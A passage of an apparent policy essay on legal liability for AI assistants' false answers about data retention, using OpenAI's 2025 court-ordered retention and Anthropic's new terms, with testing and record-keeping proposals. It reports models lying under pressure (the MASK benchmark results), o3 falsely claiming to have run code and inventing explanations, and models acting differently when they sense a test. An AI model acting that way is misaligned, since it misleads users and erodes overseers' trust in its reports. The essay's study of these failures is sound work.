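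A second approach is to hold companies liable only for errors that they know about or that keep recurring. This would focus enforcement on the failures that mislead the most people and are easiest to fix. Ramirez explained the Snapchat case in a similar way, saying that a company must revise its privacy claims once it is on notice that they are no longer true.

If companies were liable only for errors they knew about, a company could reduce its liability by not testing its assistant. Including recurring errors would fix much of this, because a regulator can ask the assistant the same question a hundred times and count the false answers without seeing the company's files. Someone would still have to decide how often an error must recur to count. An answer that is wrong 3% of the time may not look like a pattern, but it could mislead many people if the assistant is popular.

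Legislators could instead require reasonable care, as negligence law does. A company would not be liable if it had given the assistant correct information, tested its answers and responded to complaints. This standard gives companies a good reason to test, and it can take account of their size, so a dental practice would not have to test a booking assistant as thoroughly as OpenAI tests ChatGPT.

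The drawback is that users who were misled despite the company's care would have no remedy. There is no agreement yet on what careful testing of these answers involves, so early cases could turn into expensive disputes between experts. Large companies would also find it easier than small ones to produce an impressive file of test reports, whether or not the tests were any good. Congress would have to change the law for the FTC to apply this rule, since care is no defence to deception under Section 5.

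The remaining option is a safe harbour, under which a company avoids liability if it corrects the error promptly after learning of it. Snap changed My AI within about a week of the Fortune article, and most users would probably prefer a fix that fast to a settlement three years later. Companies would also have less to fear from researchers who report problems.

A correction doesn't help people who have already relied on the false answer. Someone who typed in a diagnosis last month can't take it back, and someone who believed a file was gone may have lost the chance to have it deleted before a breach. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if the company also had to notify the users it had misled. Amazon never did this when its location deletions failed. The safe harbour would also need a limit, or a company could wait for outsiders to find each error before fixing it.

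The rules give different results for three errors that are all unintended.

| Rule | One wrong answer in thousands | My AI's denial that it knew users' locations | "I've deleted it", when the company wrongly believes its deletion system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every false answer | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Known or recurring errors | Not liable | Liable, because it kept recurring | Liable if many users received the same false confirmation |
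| Lack of reasonable care | Probably not liable | Probably liable, since a few test questions would have exposed it | Depends on whether the company had checked its databases |
| Safe harbour for prompt correction | Not liable if the company corrects what it can | Probably not liable | Not liable if the company fixes the system, and perhaps tells users, once it finds out |

The rules also don't have to apply to every remedy. An order to stop giving a false answer barely burdens an honest company, so it seems fair to allow one whenever a regulator can reproduce the error, regardless of what the company knew or how careful it was. Penalties, unlike these orders, would frighten companies into refusing questions, so it makes more sense to reserve them for companies that knew about an error, or would have found it with ordinary testing, and left it in place.

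American law already works roughly this way for a first violation. The FTC can get an order without proving fault, but it needs to prove something close to dishonesty to recover money, and Florida's penalties depend on whether the company knew or should have known. The arrangement works least well after a company has signed an order, when each false answer could count as a separate violation. The FTC could reduce the pressure to have assistants refuse questions about data by saying in its final statement that it will not seek penalties for isolated errors if the company tests its assistant's answers to those questions and corrects the mistakes it finds.

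## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025: how a correct answer about retention can become false

An assistant can misinform users about their data by repeating a rule that was correct when the model learned it. In 2025 OpenAI began keeping many users' chats for longer because a court ordered it to, and Anthropic did the same by choice. At both companies, the answer "deleted within 30 days" became false for some users but stayed true for others.

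There doesn't seem to be a documented case of ChatGPT or Claude giving the outdated answer after either change, but the risk is fairly predictable given how models learn about the products they run in.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

Before May 2025, a ChatGPT user could delete a chat, or start a "Temporary Chat" that disappeared when they closed it. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it removed these chats from its systems within 30 days. A model that had learned this from OpenAI's help pages would have answered users' questions about retention correctly.

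The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, so the deleted chats might contain the best evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

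OpenAI objected that the news organisations had no evidence for their theory and could sample the tens of billions of chats it already had. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

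OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the products covered as the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores. OpenAI's court filing differed slightly in that it did not mention Team.

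The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving data from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the news organisations had named.

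The table shows the periods when OpenAI removed deleted chats within 30 days, aside from its usual legal and security exceptions.

| When the user deleted the chat | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-April 2025 | True | True |
| Mid-April to 12 May 2025 | Expected to be true, but the order probably caught some chats before OpenAI had removed them | True |
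| 13 May to late September 2025 | False, although OpenAI no longer has to keep chats from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | True |
| After 26 September 2025 | True, except for accounts linked to the listed websites | True |

The second row is an inference from OpenAI's statement that the saved data dates from April to September 2025. A chat that a user deleted in late April could still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived.

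### Why looking up the policy might not have helped

OpenAI began saving deleted chats in mid-May but did not tell the public until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025). If someone asked ChatGPT about deletion during those three weeks, an answer based on its training would probably have been that OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's lawyers knew this was no longer true, but the model had no access to that information.

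Searching OpenAI's website might not have corrected the answer either. In October 2024, OpenAI's page for API customers already said that it removed their data after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". The court order fell within that exception, so the page could stay unchanged. An assistant could have quoted it word for word and still left most readers with a false belief. They would probably imagine a police request for one suspect's account, and would not guess that OpenAI was keeping almost every consumer's deleted chats.

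The order also affected what other companies could truthfully tell their own customers. OpenAI told the court that businesses using its API, such as legal research services, rely on its retention policies when they deal with customers. Suppose the AI assistant in one of these services told a lawyer in July 2025 that OpenAI would delete her query after 30 days. Unless the service had a zero data retention agreement, that statement would have been false because of a lawsuit that involved neither her nor the service.

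Since September 2025, a model can also err by overstating how long OpenAI keeps data. A model that learned about the company from that summer's news might tell a user in 2026 that it keeps all deleted chats indefinitely. That would be wrong for most new deletions, though it would probably make people more cautious than they need to be.

The correct answer now depends on when the user deleted the chat, which is easy to leave out of a summary. In a later post about the lawsuit, OpenAI told users it had "restored your right to remove" private chats. This is accurate for new deletions, but someone in the United States who deleted a chat in July 2025 could read it and wrongly conclude that the chat was gone.

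### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic announced its change in advance. King and colleagues found that until then, it did not train on consumers' chats unless they had opted in. It also told consumers it would delete their prompts and Claude's replies from its back end within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and policy reasons, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their chats. The company would keep the data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. The setting was on by default, so users had to switch it off to refuse.

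Existing users had until 8 October to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The longer retention period covered only new chats and old chats that users resumed. Business, government, education and API customers kept their existing terms.

The next table covers the answer "Anthropic keeps your chats for 30 days" and again leaves out exceptions, such as chats flagged for breaking the rules.

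| Date | Consumers who allowed training under the new terms | Consumers who refused | Commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 August 2025 | The choice did not exist yet, and 30 days was the default | The same | Unaffected by the change |
| 28 August to 8 October 2025 | False for new or resumed chats once they had accepted | True | Unaffected |
| After 8 October 2025 | False for new or resumed chats, which Anthropic could keep for five years | True | Unaffected |

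During the six weeks in the middle, two people on the same plan could ask the same question on the same day and need different answers, because one had accepted the new terms and the other hadn't.

A Claude model trained in early 2025 would most likely have said that Anthropic kept chats for 30 days and trained on them only if the user opted in. In November, the 30-day figure would have been right for a user who had refused training, but almost five years too short for one who had left the training setting on. To answer correctly, the model would have needed to know both the new retention rule and the user's choice.

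A 30-day retention period can also start at different times. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back end within 30 days. For API customers, the period starts when Anthropic receives or generates the text, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. An assistant that confused the two might tell a consumer that Anthropic had already deleted a chat the consumer never deleted.

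### How often the right answer changes

The 30-day rule had itself replaced an earlier one. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*, an older, undated help page, lists 90 days for consumer chats and ten years for feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* records the move to 30 days, around the time Claude became available on iPhones and in the EU. Training data that included all of these pages would give a model several retention periods and little indication of which was current.

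An assistant could also pick up mistakes from news coverage, either in its training text or through a web search. *Anthropic users face a new choice* gave the deadline as 28 September, which was right until Anthropic moved it to 8 October. *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, in Tom's Guide, said that the company keeps data for five years even if users opt out of training, which contradicts Anthropic's own account.

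These changes are part of a broader pattern. Tao and colleagues identified 3,463 sentence-level edits across 74 versions of language model providers' privacy policies, or roughly 50 edits per revision. Most of these edits would not affect an answer about retention. But the count leaves out some changes that would affect one, because a company can start keeping deleted chats under a court order without editing its policy.

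The main policy may not contain the answer. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to understand how six companies used chats, and several of the policies changed as they read. They found that companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not to the supplementary pages. Tao and colleagues counted 24 privacy-related help articles for Anthropic alone.

One of those articles, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, said in a copy archived on 22 October 2025 that the company would keep chats in back-end storage for up to 30 days if the user refused training. By mid-2026 Anthropic had rewritten the page and removed that sentence. Anthropic still promised to remove chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but the page no longer gave a fixed limit for chats that the user kept. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a dated list of changes,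 doesn't mention this edit. The company may only have been tidying up an unclear sentence, since people who save their chats expect to find them there after a month. But a user or an assistant relying on the list would have missed the change.

Giving the model the current policy would help, but the model might not stick to it. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) reports that a language model answering people's questions about privacy policies relied on general knowledge in a few replies without telling the user. For example, it said that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation practices, which the policy did not specify. The study did not test for outdated answers, but such a model could also fall back on an old retention period.

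### When repeating a true claim becomes deceptive

A claim that was once true can violate Section 5 after it becomes false. The FTC charged Snapchat over its denial that it tracked location, though the denial apparently became false only when the company added an analytics service to its app.

The case against an assistant's outdated answer is probably stronger, because the assistant repeats the claim each time someone asks. If ChatGPT told a user on the Free plan in July 2025 that OpenAI would remove a deleted chat within 30 days, the statement was false when the user read it, even if the model had learned it from a page that was once accurate.

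Having no choice about keeping the chats seems a good defence to a complaint about retention, but Wang's order did not forbid OpenAI from telling users about it. OpenAI could more reasonably ask for a little time before warning users, since it was still contesting the order and the court did not confirm that Enterprise was exempt until 27 May. But it could still have given a short, general warning that a court order might delay deletion and that it was working out which products were affected.

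OpenAI would find it hard to argue that deletion was immaterial. A regulator could quote the company's objection to the order, in which it told the court that the assurance of deletion was "absolutely essential to users' ability to engage openly" with its services.

Some users described relying on the assurance. Belanger (2025), in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, reports that Aidan Hunt said he learned about the order by chance from an online forum. Hunt suggested that he would have stopped entering sensitive data sooner if he had been notified directly. He asked to join the case, but Wang refused because his privacy concerns were a side issue in a copyright dispute. The stakes can be higher for people in danger at home. Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*, warns that abuse survivors may ask a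 chatbot about restraining orders and then delete the chat, believing this removes the record.

The law is less clear when the answer was true on the day the user received it. Suppose ChatGPT correctly explained the 30-day rule in March 2025, and the user relied on it when deleting a chat in July. A regulator would have to argue that OpenAI failed to correct a false impression, or that it repeated the claim on the delete screen in July. The second argument would resemble the FTC's treatment of Snapchat's sign-up screen, and would depend on the delete screen's wording.

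Someone who deleted a chat in late April, two weeks before the order, has a weaker complaint. Any assurance they received was a statement about what OpenAI would do over the next month. OpenAI knew that the news organisations wanted it to keep such data, but the court had refused their request in January, so OpenAI had good reason to expect to delete the chat on time. Calling that assurance deceptive would mean holding OpenAI responsible for failing to predict a judge's change of mind.

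Anthropic could argue more strongly than OpenAI that it had notified users, because existing users had to respond to its pop-up before they could continue. If Claude later gave one of these users the old answer, Anthropic could say that the user had already seen the correct one. That argument would be fairly persuasive in the week after the pop-up, but less so a year later. A person who asks Claude how long Anthropic keeps their chats has probably forgotten the notice or wants to check it, and would reasonably believe a direct answer.

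In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several participants said they had picked Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic described at the time. Those protections concerned linking data across sessions rather than how long Anthropic kept it. But if privacy terms help a company win customers, an assistant that still describes the old terms after the company has weakened them could mislead people into choosing it, even if nobody at the company intended that.

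## Training and testing an assistant to describe data handling truthfully

An assistant that repeats a retention rule the company has since changed is still honest as AI researchers use the word, because it states what it learned. More honesty training would not correct the answer, but one up-to-date sentence in the system prompt probably would. Assistants also misdescribe data handling when they guess, stay in character, try to reassure people, or report actions that no software carried out. A company has to address each of these causes separately.

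### Honest answers can be false

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They argue that developers often mistake accuracy for honesty, so a model that simply knows more facts looks more honest.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They record a lie when the model contradicts its belief under pressure, and an inaccuracy when the belief is wrong.

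The table applies this to a user whose chats the company keeps for five years.

| What the model answers when asked neutrally | What it tells the user under pressure | Result under MASK | Is the user misinformed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Five years | Honest, with an accurate belief | No |
| Five years | 30 days | A lie | Yes |
| 30 days | 30 days | Honest, with an inaccurate belief | Yes |
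| 30 days | Five years | A lie, with an inaccurate belief | No |

Honesty training aims to stop a model from saying that data is kept for 30 days when it has learned that the data is kept for five years. It does not help if the model has learned the wrong retention period. The user gets the same false answer in both cases, and Section 5 does not distinguish between them.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples, partly because models often dodged the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will describe its data handling more honestly.

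Scores have risen a lot since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to make claims it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low.

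That finding matters here because a deployer would use the system prompt to tell a model to play down data collection. A model could easily classify a false "we don't keep this" as low-harm, since nothing in the conversation may yet show that the user is about to type in a diagnosis. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a similar situation in a group of MASK prompts, where the system prompt privately gives the model the facts but encourages it to give the user a false account.

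A good MASK score would still leave much of this problem untested. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, so they would not penalise "I don't remember past conversations" for suggesting that the company has no copy. They also left out obvious role-play, which can lead a model playing a therapist to promise confidentiality. Their main honesty score doesn't count evasion as lying, so it treats "I don't know, but your settings page shows this" the same as "your privacy matters to us".

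### Supplying the missing facts

Even a new model's training data is slightly out of date. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so their training data would not include any change to a retention rule that summer.

The simplest remedy is a short, dated list of facts in the system prompt, covering what the company stores, for how long, whether it trains on chats, and where users can change this. A longer policy can go in a searchable collection, with software retrieving the relevant passages when a user asks. For facts that vary by user, such as whether someone has allowed training, the assistant needs a tool that reads the user's account settings.

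Giving an assistant the privacy policy doesn't guarantee a good answer. For *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) built a browser extension that fetched a website's privacy policy and let people question GPT-4o about it. Their 22 participants asked 368 questions, and the researchers found problems in 60 of the answers (16.3%).

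*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* reports a later test that added retrieval and told the model to decline whenever the search found too little evidence in the policy. The test reran the 339 questions that did not depend on earlier messages.

| Problem | Original answers (368) | Answers given with retrieval (196) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete because the extension had fetched only part of the policy | 13 | 0 |
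| Left out relevant information | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated the policy's reassuring, marketing-like language | 12 | 0 |
| Too generic | 8 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 5 | 0 |
| Lacked a link or page layout that the plain text did not preserve | 4 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 4 | 0 |
| Seemed to contradict itself | 2 | 2 |
| Drew a wrong conclusion from the right passage | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 11 |

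Omissions and borrowed reassurance were each more than twice as common as hallucinations, and either can leave a user with a false impression. A company that tested its assistant only for invented facts would have missed most of the faulty answers. The researchers were also fairly lenient in not counting general knowledge as a hallucination if it was correct and the policy did not contradict it, since even a correct guess is a weak basis for a company's description of its own practices.

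Retrieval made the answers more reliable, but the model also answered fewer questions, declining 143 of the 339, or about 42%. The researchers judged 45 of these refusals correct because the policy did not cover the question, and another 42 acceptable because the policy was vague. In 13 cases, the extension had not fetched the whole policy. In the remaining 43, retrieval missed a relevant passage or the question required reading the policy as a whole. One person asked about security measures and got no answer, although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls.

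Those participants were asking about other companies' websites, and some of their questions were obscure. A company's own assistant will mostly get the same few questions about storage, training, location and deletion. It seems sensible to write approved facts for those questions, keep them permanently in the prompt, and use retrieval for the rest. That should prevent most needless refusals on the common questions, where they would annoy people most.

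The facts also have to come from someone who knows the systems. Snapchat's policy became inaccurate when engineers added an analytics service, and OpenAI's page for API customers did not mention the court order that had suspended deletion. If a company copies its privacy policy into the prompt, the assistant will repeat whatever is wrong with it.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Even an assistant given detailed information about data handling will get questions that information doesn't answer, and ordinary training can reward it for guessing. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If the model instead loses one point for a wrong answer, guessing improves its expected score only when it is more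 than 50% likely to be right. If it loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. A developer could reasonably choose a penalty like that for questions about a user's own data.

Recent models still guess too much. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but 15th in a measure of how often models admit ignorance or decline rather than answer wrongly. Anthropic wrote that it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5, released in July 2026, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

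Users' own wording can make this worse. Someone may ask, "Since you delete everything after a week, can I paste in my tax return?" A model that accepts the premise has confirmed a retention rule the user never asked about. *Overview*, a summary of the April 2026 card, says that even the best model in its comparison, Mythos Preview, pushed back on false premises only 80% of the time.

Training an assistant not to overclaim can also make it too cautious. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered users much less than its predecessor, but listed "wet blanket" responses as a drawback. A model that answers "I can't know that" to every question about data is irritating and may also be wrong. When Snapchat's My AI said "I do not have access to your location information," it seemed to be admitting a limit, but the statement was false because the city was in the prompt.

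Training needs matched pairs of examples. In one, the prompt contains the data retention period and the model should state it. In the other, the prompt doesn't, and the model should say it doesn't know and point to the settings page or policy. Without the first kind, the model could learn to answer every question about data with an apology.

### Characters, and answers that people like to hear

On a platform with user-made characters, the company can place its privacy facts above the character's description and tell the model that no character may contradict them. A therapist character could then say, briefly and out of character, that the company stores the chat and may train on it. Recognising when a user is asking sincerely is difficult. Keyword matching, which Meta probably used for its script about licences, would miss a question like "will anyone else ever read this?"

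This will spoil some fiction. A player in a spy story who asks whether the line is secure does not want to read about model training. A permanent notice beside the text box would interrupt the story less and wouldn't depend on the model judging correctly mid-scene.

Training can also make a model more reassuring. Developers commonly ask people to choose between two answers to the same question, then train the model towards the chosen one. A rater who doesn't know the company's retention rule will probably prefer "Don't worry, your chats are private" to "We keep your chats for up to five years unless you change a setting." Over many comparisons, the model would learn to sound comforting about data. It's unclear how much this contributes to the false answers users see. Freiberger and colleagues traced the euphemisms in their study to the policies themselves, such as TikTok's statement that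 it shares data with "trusted partners".

A developer can give raters the correct facts and ask them to reject any answer that contradicts those facts before they compare tone. It could also have a second model do the factual check. Each comparison will be slower and more expensive, and some answers will sound less warm, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for questions about stored data.

Telling the assistant to be honest is easier but has a limited effect. Ren and colleagues started the system prompt with a sentence asking for honest and truthful replies. Honesty scores rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B. A technique that adjusted the models' internal activity towards honesty did about as well, raising scores by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. These were small, old models that still lied often with the instruction in place, and current models may respond differently.

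### Reporting "deleted" only after something was deleted

Models also report actions they haven't taken. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In conversations with the researchers and many more with another AI model, o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one exchange it gave the user a large number, said it had checked that the number was prime, and blamed a copying mistake when the user showed that it wasn't.

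Transluce suggested several causes, including one that applies directly to deletion. The model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to consult. Instead of saying so, it often invented an account. If a user asks an assistant on Tuesday whether it really deleted a file on Monday, the assistant may also have no record to consult.

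Newer models do better, though not well enough for a company to rely on them. Anthropic's April 2026 tests included 500 prompts that required tools the model lacked, such as reading files or querying a database, and another 500 that referred to missing attachments or other missing material. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases on one of these sets. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the June card, Fable 5 produced dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases in a coding test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

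In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow each answer with a "confession", a separate account of which instructions it had and hadn't obeyed. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

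A confession could reveal that an assistant had said "deleted" without having a deletion tool. It would help the user only if the app showed it to them or used it to block the reply. A confession wouldn't have helped with Amazon's location data, because a model that received a success message after an incomplete deletion would have had nothing to confess.

For deletion, ordinary software is probably a better safeguard than training. The deletion tool can return a receipt listing what it removed, what it scheduled for removal and what it left in place. The app can show users this receipt and hold back any reply in which the model claims a deletion without one. Users will more often see "removed from your history, and from our backups within 30 days" instead of "done". They may find that less satisfying, but they can decide what to do about the backups.

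### What developers tell their models about honesty

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish rules for how their models should behave, and both sets forbid much of the conduct that would count as deceptive under consumer law.

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version rules out even white lies, and it bars Claude from creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective emphasis. That would cover a Claude model that said "I don't store our conversations" while knowing that Anthropic stored them. Companies that build products on Claude may give it a persona, restrict its topics and keep their instructions confidential, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

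OpenAI's Model Spec says that, by default, its models should not mislead users, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The rule on withholding goes further than MASK and is close to the FTC's approach to omissions. The Spec also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the company building the product, then the user's. That company's instruction to avoid a topic therefore normally takes priority over a user's questions about it. When the topic is the user's own data, the model has to judge when withholding information becomes misleading, which My AI apparently failed to do with its instruction about location.

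Both documents are mainly about deliberate deception. Although both call for appropriate uncertainty, neither can prevent a model from sincerely giving an outdated retention period. The system prompt matters more for preventing that error. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps. In May 2025, the prompt for Claude Opus 4 told the model to respond to product questions by saying it didn't know and pointing to the support site. This is a good instruction for a model whose information may be out of date, though a user worried about a chat would rather have the answer.

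Under a less careful line in the same prompt, Claude was to tell users who seemed unhappy that it could not retain or learn from the conversation, and to suggest pressing a button that sends feedback to Anthropic. It was true that the model could not retain the conversation or learn from it. But Anthropic kept the chat, and if a user pressed the button, the company also received a copy that it stored for longer than ordinary chats. A user could reasonably have taken "cannot retain" to mean that nobody had a record. A person apparently wrote the ambiguous sentence, so training the model would not have removed it, but a privacy lawyer reading the prompt might have.

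Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, but the September card shows that a model can fall short of them. The rules may also create legal risk for the developer, because a regulator could treat a public statement that a model never deceives users as an advertising claim.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a company's assistant answers ten million questions a year about whether the company stores chats. Before launch, the company asks it 3,000 such questions, each in a fresh conversation, and it answers all of them correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero.

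If the assistant answers wrongly with probability *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent answers right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate that a perfect score does not rule out at the 95% level. For 3,000 questions the limit is about 0.1%, because an assistant that errs once in a thousand answers would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

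| Correct answers in a row | Upper limit on the error rate (95%) | False answers that this allows in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1,000 |

These figures are upper limits, so the real number may be much lower. A single wrong answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 16,000 false answers a year. Short questions are cheap to run automatically, so a large company has little excuse for stopping at 100.

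The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask. Repeating "Do you store my chats?" 3,000 times shows only how the assistant handles that sentence. Users also write "is this off the record?", "who can see this?" and "you won't tell anyone, right?", in many languages and with typos.

An assistant can have a serious fault that appears only in rare situations. Suppose 1% of the questions come up in conversations with therapist characters, and the assistant answers half of those falsely, giving 50,000 false answers a year. A test that used only the default assistant would find none of them, however many questions it included. A sample of 3,000 that matched real use would contain about 30 questions to therapist characters and should turn up about 15 errors. But splitting 3,000 questions evenly among 30 situations leaves only 100 for each, so even if the test found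 no errors in a situation, the true error rate there could be as high as about 3%. A company should probably run one large test that reflects ordinary use, and separate large tests of the situations where a false answer would do the most harm, such as deletion and therapy.

Long chats need their own tests. After a hundred messages, the facts in the system prompt may influence the reply less than what the user and the assistant have written since. An assistant that gave a wrong answer earlier may also stick to it, which the MASK benchmark tests with a group of prompts called "doubling down". A tester can insert a false statement about storage near the start of a conversation and see whether the assistant corrects it when the user asks again.

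Someone also has to grade thousands of answers. Ren and colleagues used a language model and found that the full automated process agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. That is accurate enough to compare models that lie in a quarter or half of cases, but far too rough to establish an error rate of one in a thousand. Grading answers about data should be easier because the company can give the grader the correct answer. People should still read every answer the grader marks wrong and a random sample of those it passes. Otherwise, a grader that always marks "I don't store chats" as true could pass thousands of false answers.

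A passing result applies only to the version tested. The company should rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or its data practices, even if the policy's wording stays the same. After Anthropic's 2025 change, a proper test of Claude would have needed both accounts that allowed training and accounts that refused it. When the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, the company's lawyers would have had to prompt the retest.

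Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

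A plain question about storage looks much like ordinary use, so test awareness is probably a smaller problem here than in elaborate audits. It could matter more when the test's system prompt pushes the assistant to lie. More broadly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the company's own alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Checking a sample of real answers after launch would help with both test awareness and failures that tests miss.

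### What a company should be able to show

To prove it took care, a company would need records made at the time, because it can't later reconstruct what a model would have said under an old prompt. These records could decide the case under a rule of reasonable care, but under current law they would mainly affect the size of any penalty. The table lists the most useful records, along with the drawbacks of each measure for the assistant's users.

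| Measure | Record to keep | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about data in the system prompt | Each dated version, who confirmed each fact, and how they checked it | Slightly longer prompts, and stiffer answers to common questions |
| Retrieval from the policy | The passages behind each test answer, and how often the assistant declined | Refusals when the search misses the passage |
| Training to admit ignorance | Results with the facts present and with them missing | More answers that send users elsewhere |
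| Privacy facts that override characters | Tests of popular characters, including sincere and playful questions | Interrupted fiction |
| Raters who know the correct facts | The instructions and fact sheets that raters received | Less comforting answers |
| Deletion receipts | Tool logs, and searches of the databases for marked test records | Slower and more complicated confirmations |
| Testing before launch and after changes | Questions, settings, full results and the error limit | Delays to new features |
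| Complaints and corrections | When a report arrived, when the fix went live, and whether the company told affected users | Little, apart from extra notices |

The checks behind the facts are probably the most valuable of these. Amazon's records wrongly listed its location deletion problem as corrected, so a company should keep the results of its database searches as well as a note that the problem is fixed.

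A small deployer can do far less and still be careful. A dental practice with a booking assistant could write ten lines of facts about its data handling, get its supplier to confirm how long it keeps messages, and test the assistant with 100 varied questions. If the test finds no false answers and patients ask about their data 2,000 times a year, the assistant could still give up to about 60 false answers a year. The developer can reasonably do the heavier testing, since it can spread the cost across all its customers.

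Good records can also count against a company that leaves a known error in place, so the company should assign each failed test an owner and a repair date, and record the result of the retest. If a repair will take weeks, the app can show a fixed, approved answer to the affected question in the meantime.

The company can check the assistant's accuracy without storing everyone's conversations. For most purposes, it can keep the test questions, the versions of the prompt and model in use, and counts of wrong answers from a sample of live chats. If it keeps full chats for these checks, it creates another copy of what users typed, and the assistant's answer about retention has to include that copy.
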